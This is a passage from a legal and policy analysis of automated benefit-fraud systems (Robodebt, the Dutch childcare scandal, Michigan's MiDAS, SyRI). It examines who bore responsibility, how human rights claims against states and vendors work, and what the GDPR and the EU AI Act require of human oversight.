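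People also chose many of the targets. A special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat, and the authority stopped the allowances of their customers as a group. In the best-known case, in 2014, about 300 families lost their allowances because they had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. News reports often blame the scandal on the model. For example, NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes it to an algorithm that led to thousands of false accusations.

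The repayment rule turned inspections into disasters. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The allowance covers 90 percent, or €9,000, and the mother has to pay the other €1,000, but she can prove that she paid only €800. Under a proportional rule, her allowance would be 90 percent of €9,800, or €8,820, and she would repay €180. The tax authority instead treated her as entitled to nothing and demanded the full €9,000. If the same problem affected three years, she owed €27,000. The authority often refused payment plans to parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

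Unlike in Robodebt, officials did look at the files. But they believed they could not reduce a debt, even if they noticed that a mother was €200 short, because the authority read the law as requiring full repayment. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with that reading until October 2019.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman also criticised the authority's handling of the case in August 2017.

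### Resignation and repair

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority and successive ministers, but also parliament, which had passed a harsh law and pressed for toughness, and the courts, which had upheld a strict reading of that law for years. A second parliamentary inquiry reached a similarly broad conclusion in 2024.

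On January 15, 2021, the whole Dutch government resigned. A cabinet can hardly take more political responsibility than that, but the election was only two months away, the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Mark Rutte also led the next government. Two ministers with more direct responsibility for the tax authority left office for good. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal case that month, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity from prosecution for this kind of work.

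In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each affected parent after a quick check, with fuller assessments to follow. By early 2024 it had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, most of them connected with the scandal. Of this, €160 million went to private creditors.

A quick check favours payment over accuracy, which made sense after years of treating innocent parents as cheats, but it also led to payments to people who were not victims. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 such people had received €30,000 or more, despite warnings from officials. That would total at least €600 million. The number is uncertain because NRC relied on seven unnamed insiders and on internal emails and memos, and nobody can say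 with confidence how many parents the authority wronged.

Some of the worst-affected families are still waiting for a final settlement. In a February letter to the senate, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Finance announced the end of the last full assessments but acknowledged that parents with further losses had been waiting a long time for one. In March, the government told members of parliament in its *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that it was still setting up the method for calculating complicated losses. By then, twelve years had passed since the Eindhoven families' allowances stopped. Palmen, whose memo could have shortened that time considerably, became the state secretary in charge of compensation in 2024.

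### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program opened a fraud case when a former employer disputed a claim, or when tax records seemed to show that someone had earned wages while drawing benefits. In the second kind of case, it averaged income as Robodebt did, but over a shorter period. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would divide the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter, so she would appear to have earned $100 a week in January. Judge Lawson, who heard one of the lawsuits, gave the most detailed account of the system in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the US District Court for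 the Eastern District of Michigan.

The program then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The questionnaire did not contain the word "fraud". Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no means of judging it. Answering "no" to the first question had no effect. The second question offered eight answers, and MiDAS classified anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as having committed fraud. It did the same to anyone who failed to reply within about ten days. Only the answer "other" took the case out of the automatic process.

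Most people whom the system found guilty had simply not replied to its notices. It searched up to six years of past claims and used whatever address was on file. Many notices came back undelivered, and some were never sent. The state's auditors found that staff had failed to answer over 90 percent of calls to the number on the notices.

A finding of fraud could carry a penalty of four times the benefits, plus interest of 1 percent a month. On $400 of benefits from four years earlier, the bill would be $3,232. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS started collecting the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She said she learned of the finding while preparing to file for bankruptcy, although her testimony suggests she had some idea of it before then. She admitted deleting the agency's emails.

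### How often MiDAS was wrong

In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93 percent, did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Courts have said the state's Auditor General did this review, but according to reports from the time, the agency did it itself. Others have since questioned the figure, according to the 2023 dissent. Some people cleared of fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

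The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. It reversed 47.5 percent of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages played a part in 72 percent of the reversals. Staff involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But staff applied the same decision rules as MiDAS, including treating silence as fraud, so they would have made many of the same mistakes.

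By August 2017 the agency had reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, as MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported. It reversed about 44,000 of those cases and refunded $20.8 million. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases* adds that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

Here too, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against using the decision rules to find fraud. It is unclear from the record whether he told Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, or her predecessor. In August 2015 Moffett-Massey turned off the automatic fraud findings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official warned her that automated systems were not allowed to make such findings,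 and she replied that her staff had found no rule against it. Geskey later drafted a letter defending the same position. In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017).

### Suing the state

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the unemployment agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September 2015 it admitted that he had been entitled to every payment, and it gave the money back. Bauserman also joined a lawsuit seeking compensation for the way the agency had treated him and others.

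The case went to Michigan's highest court twice. The first time, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the court held that the six-month deadline began when the agency took someone's property, which saved Bauserman's claim but not that of another claimant, Karl Williams.

The second dispute was about whether a state owes damages when it violates its own constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that it does, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. The majority found ordinary benefit appeals inadequate because they could correct a wrong finding but not compensate claimants for being denied a fair hearing. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement,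 would have kept an older test that lets courts award damages in some cases, but she thought the claimants failed it.

The majority also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions whether or not they were following official policy. This matters when many people are involved, because a claimant does not have to find the person who approved the questionnaire or the one who left calls unanswered.

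The state settled for $20 million three months later. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval on January 29, 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. Bridge Michigan reports that just over 3,000 people were to share the money, less than $6,700 each on average. The agency's errors had affected more than 40,000 people. The six-month deadline probably explains part of the difference, because many of those affected had lost their money well before anyone sued. The agency's new director said the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system". But according to the agency's own witness, the agency had controlled the decision rules.

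### Suing the officials and the vendors

In a separate federal case, Cahoo and other claimants sued officials personally, along with the companies that had helped create MiDAS. Under a federal law known as Section 1983, a person can claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state power.

Two companies were still in the case in 2021. FAST Enterprises had adapted its existing software to the agency's needs and promised that the letters would meet legal requirements for delivery. CSG Government Solutions, a consultant, had recommended averaging wages and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties were too harsh. It had also given some good advice, which the agency ignored, such as telling people plainly that they were suspected of fraud.

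CSG's part in removing human review is less clear. Judge Lawson's 2020 ruling describes a CSG report in which an examiner would check each decision the system recommended and would need a manager's approval to depart from it. In March 2021, however, Lawson pointed to the tender that CSG had helped the state write. Vendors had to follow this document, and it asked for software that could decide every kind of issue "without staff intervention".

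Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions. In the 2021 ruling, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against them. His reasoning would apply to many vendors. Several parties can cause the same injury, so the agency's part did not rule out theirs. The harm was also foreseeable, since a system built to find fraud automatically when people failed to reply was likely to punish people who had never seen the letter. FAST said that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but state law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a program is not a representative. In an earlier appeal, the court had observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" in response to the suggestion that the software was to blame.

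The claimants did worse against the officials. Officials have "qualified immunity", which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit denied them this protection, assuming that MiDAS had cut off people's benefits without warning. The evidence later showed that the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and that the agency took their money months or years afterwards. The same court decided in June 2023, by two votes to one, that no earlier case had clearly covered that situation, so Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune.

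The majority agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend and that letting a program judge intent made no sense. But Section 1983 holds officials liable only for their own actions, and the claimants had not shown that either supervisor was responsible for the undelivered letters. The trial judge also had not held the supervisors responsible for the automatic findings. The third judge dissented, calling the two supervisors the masters of the whole program, and wanted a jury to decide.

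The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at that point. The Michigan case shows that people can sue a vendor for its part in an unconstitutional system, but no ruling had yet required either company to pay.

### Whether anyone was responsible

Matthias's argument does not explain these failures, because it applies to systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and MiDAS followed fixed rules. Anyone who worked through an example like Liam's could have seen the problem in a few minutes. Only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data. Perhaps nobody could have predicted which parents the model would pick, but the authority knew what would happen to them afterwards, because it applied the repayment rule itself.

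| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | No | The model that picked files did, the repayment rule did not | No |
| Human judgement that was missing | Checking pay records | Reducing a debt to a fair amount | Deciding whether someone meant to cheat |
| Early internal warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | Palmen, 2017 | Geskey, date unclear |
| Consequences for individuals | Findings of misconduct and corruption, no prosecutions | Ministers resigned, no prosecutions | Director reassigned, two supervisors immune |
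| State of compensation | Second settlement approved in 2026 | Unfinished in 2026 | Settlement approved in 2024 |

The Dutch scandal comes closest to a culpability gap, though not because of machine learning. A caseworker who demanded €9,000 from a mother could cite the highest court, the judges could cite the statute, and the members of parliament who passed it could say they never intended such results. Each excuse has some force, at least until 2017, but people who did nothing after reading Palmen's memo and the ombudsman's report had a much weaker excuse.

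In Australia and Michigan, responsibility existed but was hard to enforce. In Australia, claimants could not prove what officials knew until an inquiry with special powers opened the files. In Michigan, the courts spent years deciding whom people could legally sue before anyone was paid.

These cases are among the best-documented failures of automated government, and in each of them somebody raised the objection with the agency while there was still time to act on it. But they cannot show that true gaps in responsibility never occur, since they are famous partly because investigators found documents and people to criticise. If an agency harmed people through a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, there would be no suppressed memo to find and probably no royal commission.

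### Who bore the cost

Claimants bore the losses first, often for years, and taxpayers then funded most of what governments repaid. Individual officials lost at most their jobs or reputations. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but such a fine only moves public money from one part of the state to another.

Making the public pay is defensible because no official could have repaid $751 million, and a claimant who had to prove one person's fault might get nothing, as happened to Cahoo in her case against the two supervisors. But the agency itself may lose little money. According to the 2023 dissent, the Michigan agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was in use. The refunds and the settlement came to $40.8 million. Some of the fund's growth may have had nothing to do with false accusations, but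 the agency did not even have to pay the $20 million settlement from that fund. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the legislature had set aside the money for it.

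## What human rights law demands of states and companies

Patti Jo Cahoo lost her case against two Michigan supervisors partly because she could not connect either of them to the letters that never arrived. In a human rights claim, the defendant is the state, so the claimant does not have to identify an official at fault and can win some cases in which nobody is to blame. Winning is harder when a private company made the decision, and the outcome varies widely between countries.

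### Responsibility without fault

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Courts now treat most of them as settled law. According to the commission's commentary, available online from the African human rights institute IHRDA, a state can be responsible without intending any harm, unless the obligation it broke includes a mental element. Most human rights obligations have no such element, but the ban on genocide does, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group.

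Yeung compares violating a right to trespassing. A walker who strays onto someone's land has infringed the owner's right, even if he was following a faulty map.

In an earlier example, a city's fraud score began to flag tenants who are paid weekly, because of a change that nobody could reasonably have expected. Suppose the city stopped the allowance of one of these tenants, Daniel, for three months. In Europe, Daniel could claim that the city had interfered with his property, because the European Court of Human Rights treats a benefit as a possession if national law entitles the person to it. He would win without showing that anyone had been careless, because the law entitled him to the money and no law allowed the city to withhold it.

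Daniel would then receive the payments he was owed and perhaps some compensation, but no one would have been held at fault, which is fair if no one was. He might also never learn why the model flagged him, since a court can find that the city had no legal ground to stop his payments without itself examining how the model works. His victory would not automatically help the other weekly-paid tenants or make public how many there were.

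In *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that Croatia had violated a woman's right to property by making her alone pay for an employment office's mistake, even though she had gained from it. The office had paid her unemployment benefit for nearly three years after her entitlement ended, though she had not deceived anyone, and then demanded the money back with interest.

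American constitutional law often requires claimants to prove more than harm. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the jail stairs, and the US Supreme Court held that carelessness alone does not violate the right to due process. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a practice that harms one racial group more than another violates the guarantee of equal protection only if officials intended to discriminate. A benefits model that nobody meant to be biased would usually pass that test. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, held in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) that claimants can establish indirect discrimination without proving intent. The term "strict responsibility" therefore describes European human rights law well but American law only partly.

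### The steps of a claim

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. Some of its rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, but governments may interfere with most of the others if they have good enough reasons. Courts usually assess a claim about one of these other rights by asking the six questions below. The right-hand column shows how The Hague District Court (2020) dealt with them when Dutch civil rights groups challenged SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, as a violation of the right to private life.

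| Question | In the SyRI case |
|---|---|
| Was there an interference with a right? | Yes, both sides agreed |
| Is the state answerable for it? | Yes, a minister ran the system |
| Did it have a clear enough basis in law? | The court left this open |
| Did it serve a legitimate aim? | Yes, combating fraud |
| Was it proportionate to that aim? | No |
| Was there an effective remedy? | The court left this open |

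Dutch agencies had been combining their records for years before SyRI gained its own legal basis in 2014. In a 2005 project covering 65 municipalities, officials compared water consumption with benefit files to check how many people lived at an address. SyRI let municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and labour inspectors link up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. A model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more for less probable ones. If someone's total passed a cut-off and analysts agreed, the minister issued a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating.

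The two sides disagreed about how serious the interference was. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The court could not tell who was right because the government refused to disclose the model, in case people changed their behaviour to avoid it. The judges accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. They also held that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed. The report could be kept in the register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

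The court was generous to the government in assessing SyRI's aim. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results. The court replied that fraud cost enough to justify such a system, and that the government did not have to prove beforehand that it worked. This makes the next step harder, because the intrusion must be weighed against a benefit nobody has measured.

SyRI failed on proportionality, mainly because nobody outside the government could check it. The law did not disclose the indicators or how they had been validated. People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and others could not know whether officials had used their data properly. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court did not consider this unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that, with so much data, the model would link risk to low income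 or an immigrant background. The judges could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk without seeing the model.

Analysts checked the hits for errors, but the court found this insufficient because their method for making the final selection was also secret. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, so no one assessed the effect of combining the data. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

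In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court tolerated a secret formula because a judge, not the score, determined the sentence. Officials likewise decided whether a SyRI report led to a penalty, and the law forbade them to rely on the report alone, but the Dutch court still counted the secrecy against the government. The Dutch approach seems better, because someone who does not know how a score was produced will struggle to correct it.

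The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the groups that had sued or the people they represented. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the danger to the poorest, and the American Society of International Law quotes him calling the ruling a "clear victory". The victory was limited for people SyRI had flagged. The court refused to order the government to disclose the models, noting that the claimants could ask an administrative court, or to destroy the data. It awarded legal costs of about €3,250 and no compensation.

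The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and some private ones, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". When a court rules that a law lacks safeguards, the legislature can still pass a new law with different safeguards.

### When a company makes the decision

A vendor wrote the program, but the city stopped Ruth's allowance. In a human rights claim, stopping it counts as the city's own act, even if its officials barely understood the code. Medicare's WISeR model is a harder case because private companies themselves refuse patients treatment.

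Article 5 of the commission's articles covers such companies. Under the United Nations' *Text of the articles*, if the law empowers a private body "to exercise elements of the governmental authority", whatever the body does in that capacity counts as an act of the state. The idea is older than modern outsourcing. In a reply to the organisers of a 1930 conference, quoted in the commentary on IHRDA's site, Germany argued that a state should answer for a body that polices an area on its behalf just as it answers for its own officials.

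The articles do not define governmental authority. According to the commentary, it depends on what powers a body has, how it got them, what they are for and how accountable it is to the government. WISeR's companies would probably count as exercising governmental authority, since a federal agency gave them the power to make decisions that Medicare's regional contractors must follow. A firm that only sells scores to an agency probably would not, but the agency would still be responsible for what it did with the scores.

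For a state to be responsible, the conduct must be attributable to it and must also breach one of its obligations, as Maddocks explains in writing about abuses by private contractors at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The contractors' own criminal liability is a separate matter. Someone who wants to hold the company responsible for a rights violation generally has to rely on national law, and British and American courts have been reluctant to help.

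Under Britain's Human Rights Act, a private body must respect Convention rights when it carries out "functions of a public nature". The claimant in *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007) was an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who lived in a care home owned by a private company, Southern Cross. The council had placed her there and paid most of the fees. After a dispute with her family, the company wanted her to leave, and she argued that this would violate her right to respect for her home.

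The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided by three to two that Southern Cross was not performing a public function. The majority reasoned that it was a commercial business selling a service under contract, with no special legal powers over its residents. They also distinguished the council's duty to arrange care from the work of providing it. Lord Bingham and Lady Hale dissented because the state had taken on the task of looking after people who could not look after themselves, and was paying for it.

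In 2008 Parliament reversed the result for care homes where a public body arranges the place, but it did not change the general test. A company that ran Ruth's program for a British city would have a weaker defence than Southern Cross, because deciding whether someone keeps a statutory allowance is closer to exercising legal power than serving meals is. If the company only supplied the software, it could argue that it had sold a product and the city had performed the function.

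The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a claimant who sues a company for violating it has to show "state action". Courts ask whether the company performed a function that traditionally belongs to the state alone, whether the government compelled the company's conduct, or whether the two acted together. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing homes had decided to move patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, to cheaper care. The state paid the medical bills of more than 90 percent of the homes' patients. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the decisions rested on the medical judgement of private professionals.

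Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, propose applying the doctrine to companies that supply AI for government decisions. In lawsuits over benefits and other public decisions, they noticed that agencies tended to say they did not understand the system well enough to explain or repair it, while the vendor was not a defendant. Crawford and Schultz argue that a vendor whose system directly shapes an official decision is doing the government's work, unlike one that sells it office furniture, and that courts should hold it to the same constitutional duties. In a case like *Blum*, their argument would apply to a vendor whose software, rather than a doctor, chose who had to move.

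Their argument is strongest for a system like MiDAS, which made findings of fraud by itself, and Judge Lawson allowed constitutional claims against two of its vendors to proceed. It is weaker when software only informs an official. A court would have to decide when a supplier of calculations becomes part of the government, since even a spreadsheet shapes decisions. But the proposal would help claimants, because vendors might not be able to claim the qualified immunity that protected officials in Cahoo's case. The Supreme Court refused that immunity to the guards of a private prison company in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997).

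Section 1983, the law Cahoo used, would not help Medicare patients much because it covers people who exercise the power of a state such as Michigan, not that of the federal government. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner claim constitutional damages from a company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison service. If a WISeR company wrongly refuses a patient, the patient can appeal but is unlikely to get constitutional damages from the company.

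### Protecting people from private firms

Many companies that make public-value decisions do not act for a government. No rule of attribution makes a state responsible for Facebook's decisions to remove content. The commission's commentary, as IHRDA reproduces it, describes the rules as "limitative", meaning that a state is not responsible for private conduct that falls outside them.

A state can violate human rights by failing to protect people from private firms. Yeung relies on this duty to protect, known as a "positive obligation", to argue that European governments must pass and enforce laws that bind technology companies, instead of trusting the companies' ethics codes. For example, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had recorded an engineer's online messages, including some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the internet at work for personal purposes. Romanian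 courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights found by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his right to private life, because its courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

Romania was responsible for what its own courts had failed to do, not for the company's monitoring. This brings back something close to a fault requirement, because the state's duty is to take reasonable steps. A government that passed and enforced a sensible law can defend itself even if a company broke that law.

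A state also has a good deal of freedom in choosing how to protect people's rights. In *Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a private shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there against a plan to build on a playing field. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because they could still campaign elsewhere. It left open whether it would decide differently if a private owner controlled the only place where people could effectively speak. Someone whose post a platform removes would have to argue that the platform is such a place, which is difficult while there are other places to speak.

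The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. According to EuroDIG's *Human rights and human agency*, they affirm that states must protect rights and provide remedies, while businesses have a responsibility to respect rights and assess the effects of what they do. Before selling the program that cut off Ruth, the vendor should have asked which tenants it might wrongly cut off. If the vendor contributed to the harm, it should help put it right. Even if it did not, it should try to reduce harm directly linked to its product, so it could not excuse itself by saying that the city chose the settings.

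The principles are not binding, and Ruth could not sue the vendor for ignoring them. They matter most when a government makes them a condition of doing business. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied them to organisations that buy and use AI, and urged states to require checks on human rights risks. A public buyer has more influence than most customers because it can refuse to sign. But as the WISeR contracts showed, the buyer may have as strong a financial motive as the vendor, because it wants the savings.

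### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, drew it up together with countries from other continents. Its main duties on responsibility are these:

- Governments must ensure accountability for harm that AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
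- They must provide accessible and effective remedies for violations, as far as their existing international obligations require them.
- People must be able to complain to an authority, and to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially influenced.
- Independent bodies with enough power, expertise and money must oversee compliance.

If the third of these had applied in the Netherlands, the SyRI claimants could have used it to demand an explanation of the model. But the treaty creates no court and leaves each country to choose its own methods. It exempts national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security.

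The treaty also covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A program in which people wrote every rule probably does not count, so the treaty would not have covered Robodebt, MiDAS or the program that stopped Ruth's allowance. The older human rights conventions do not have this limit, because they protect people from interference by any means.

The duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which would include a company that decides benefit claims for a ministry. For other companies, each country must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* differ. Norway will apply the duties to private actors directly, while Ukraine has chosen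 other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, together with other EU law where relevant.

The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but only one ratification, made on May 15 by the EU, which is not a Council member state. The treaty therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

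### Harms spread across many people

Yeung doubts that individual claims are enough to protect rights, however well the law defines them. Courts are better at remedying large harms to a few people than small harms to many. Victims of an automated system may not know that it harmed them, or be unable to prove how. People can also sign away some of their rights, as users do when they exchange personal data for a free service. She therefore wants well-funded enforcement agencies and easier ways to complain collectively.

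The SyRI case supports her on both the problem and the remedy. Two writers had joined the lawsuit as individuals, but The Hague District Court rejected their claims because they had not shown it was plausible that SyRI was processing their data. SyRI did not notify people when it processed their data. The interest groups won without naming anyone SyRI had flagged, because Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect a general interest.

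Few claimants elsewhere have that advantage. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspected criminals. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses could claim damages, because a false label that no other business had seen had not harmed the rest. By that reasoning, many people with a SyRI report would have had no case.

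The Strasbourg court normally hears complaints only from victims, but it has made exceptions. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a journalist challenge a secret phone-tapping system without proof that anyone had listened to him. In 2024 it let an association of older Swiss women sue over climate change while rejecting the claims of four individual members, though it tied this exception to the special nature of climate change. The court can also use one case to direct a government to fix a fault that affects many people. Under the European Social Charter, trade unions and approved organisations can complain about a country's practices without naming a victim, but only 16 countries have accepted this procedure, and governments can ignore its findings more easily than a court judgment.

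The other part of Yeung's objection concerns harm to public life itself, which better procedures would not address. For example, she says a right to meaningful human contact might let one person insist on speaking to an official, but it would not stop a society from gradually handing its dealings with people to machines. She thinks rights depend on social conditions that no single claimant owns, and that states need institutions to watch over those conditions.

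She is right that courts tend to miss such harms. The SyRI claimants argued that searching only poor districts would uncover more fraud there and so confirm the districts' bad reputation, which would affect even residents the system never flagged. The court addressed the danger of biased risk reports but did not rule separately on the stigma. It is less clear that a new kind of right would help, because judges would have to decide how much automation a society can bear, and they have no better claim to decide that than the people who will live with it.

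Much the same applies to the margin chosen in Ruth's program. A court is unlikely to find that a margin of 10 percent violates human rights and one of 12 percent does not. But judges can strike down a system because nobody outside the government can check it, and leave the council to argue about the margin in public.

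## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws on automated decisions give people more specific rights than human rights law does. A person affected by a decision might be able to insist on an explanation, a chance to reply or a fresh review by an official. But some of the most useful rights apply only if no human played a real part in the decision, so an agency can shed duties by having an official approve each letter. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British law from London's local government technology office, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and that the agency must also carry out the review competently and in time. An agency that uses review only to avoid the "solely automated" label has little reason to do it well.

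### The EU's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a housing allowance is a legal effect. The article covers programs that follow written rules as well as learned models, so it would apply to the program that cut off Ruth.

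An organisation may still leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Benefit agencies normally rely on a law, so Ruth's protection would depend on what her parliament wrote into it. Responsibility falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. That would be the city, even if the system ran entirely on the vendor's computers. Police forces come under a separate directive.

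In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted the facts about her, because in its view the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

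The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't have one, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The same reasoning weakens the defence that an official made the final decision. But the court did not say how often a score must determine the outcome. An agency is probably covered if its staff follow the score 99 times in 100, but might not be if they follow it 80 times in 100.

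A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data had been used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation. Under this rule, Eric Loomis would have had a much better chance of learning how COMPAS scored him than he had in the Wisconsin court, which left him without access to the formula.

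### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties for "high-risk" systems, whether or not a human makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or stop essential benefits. A vendor can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system only prepares a human decision, but not if the system profiles people, as a fraud score does. The Act excludes military systems. Like the Council of Europe's treaty, it also excludes hand-coded systems such as Ruth's original program.

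| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, usually the vendor | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a benefits agency | Choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
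| 27 | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use, including who could suffer harm and how people will oversee the system |
| 86 | The deployer | Explain the system's role in a harmful decision, and the main elements of that decision, to anyone who asks |

Dividing the work between vendor and agency makes sense because the vendor that builds a stop button can't give Omar permission to press it. None of these articles sets a minimum review time per case, though a court could decide that an overseer who gets two minutes for each one lacks the necessary "support".

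Most of these requirements are not yet in force. The duties for benefit systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency that installs a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but that is too early for many of the systems that matter most here.

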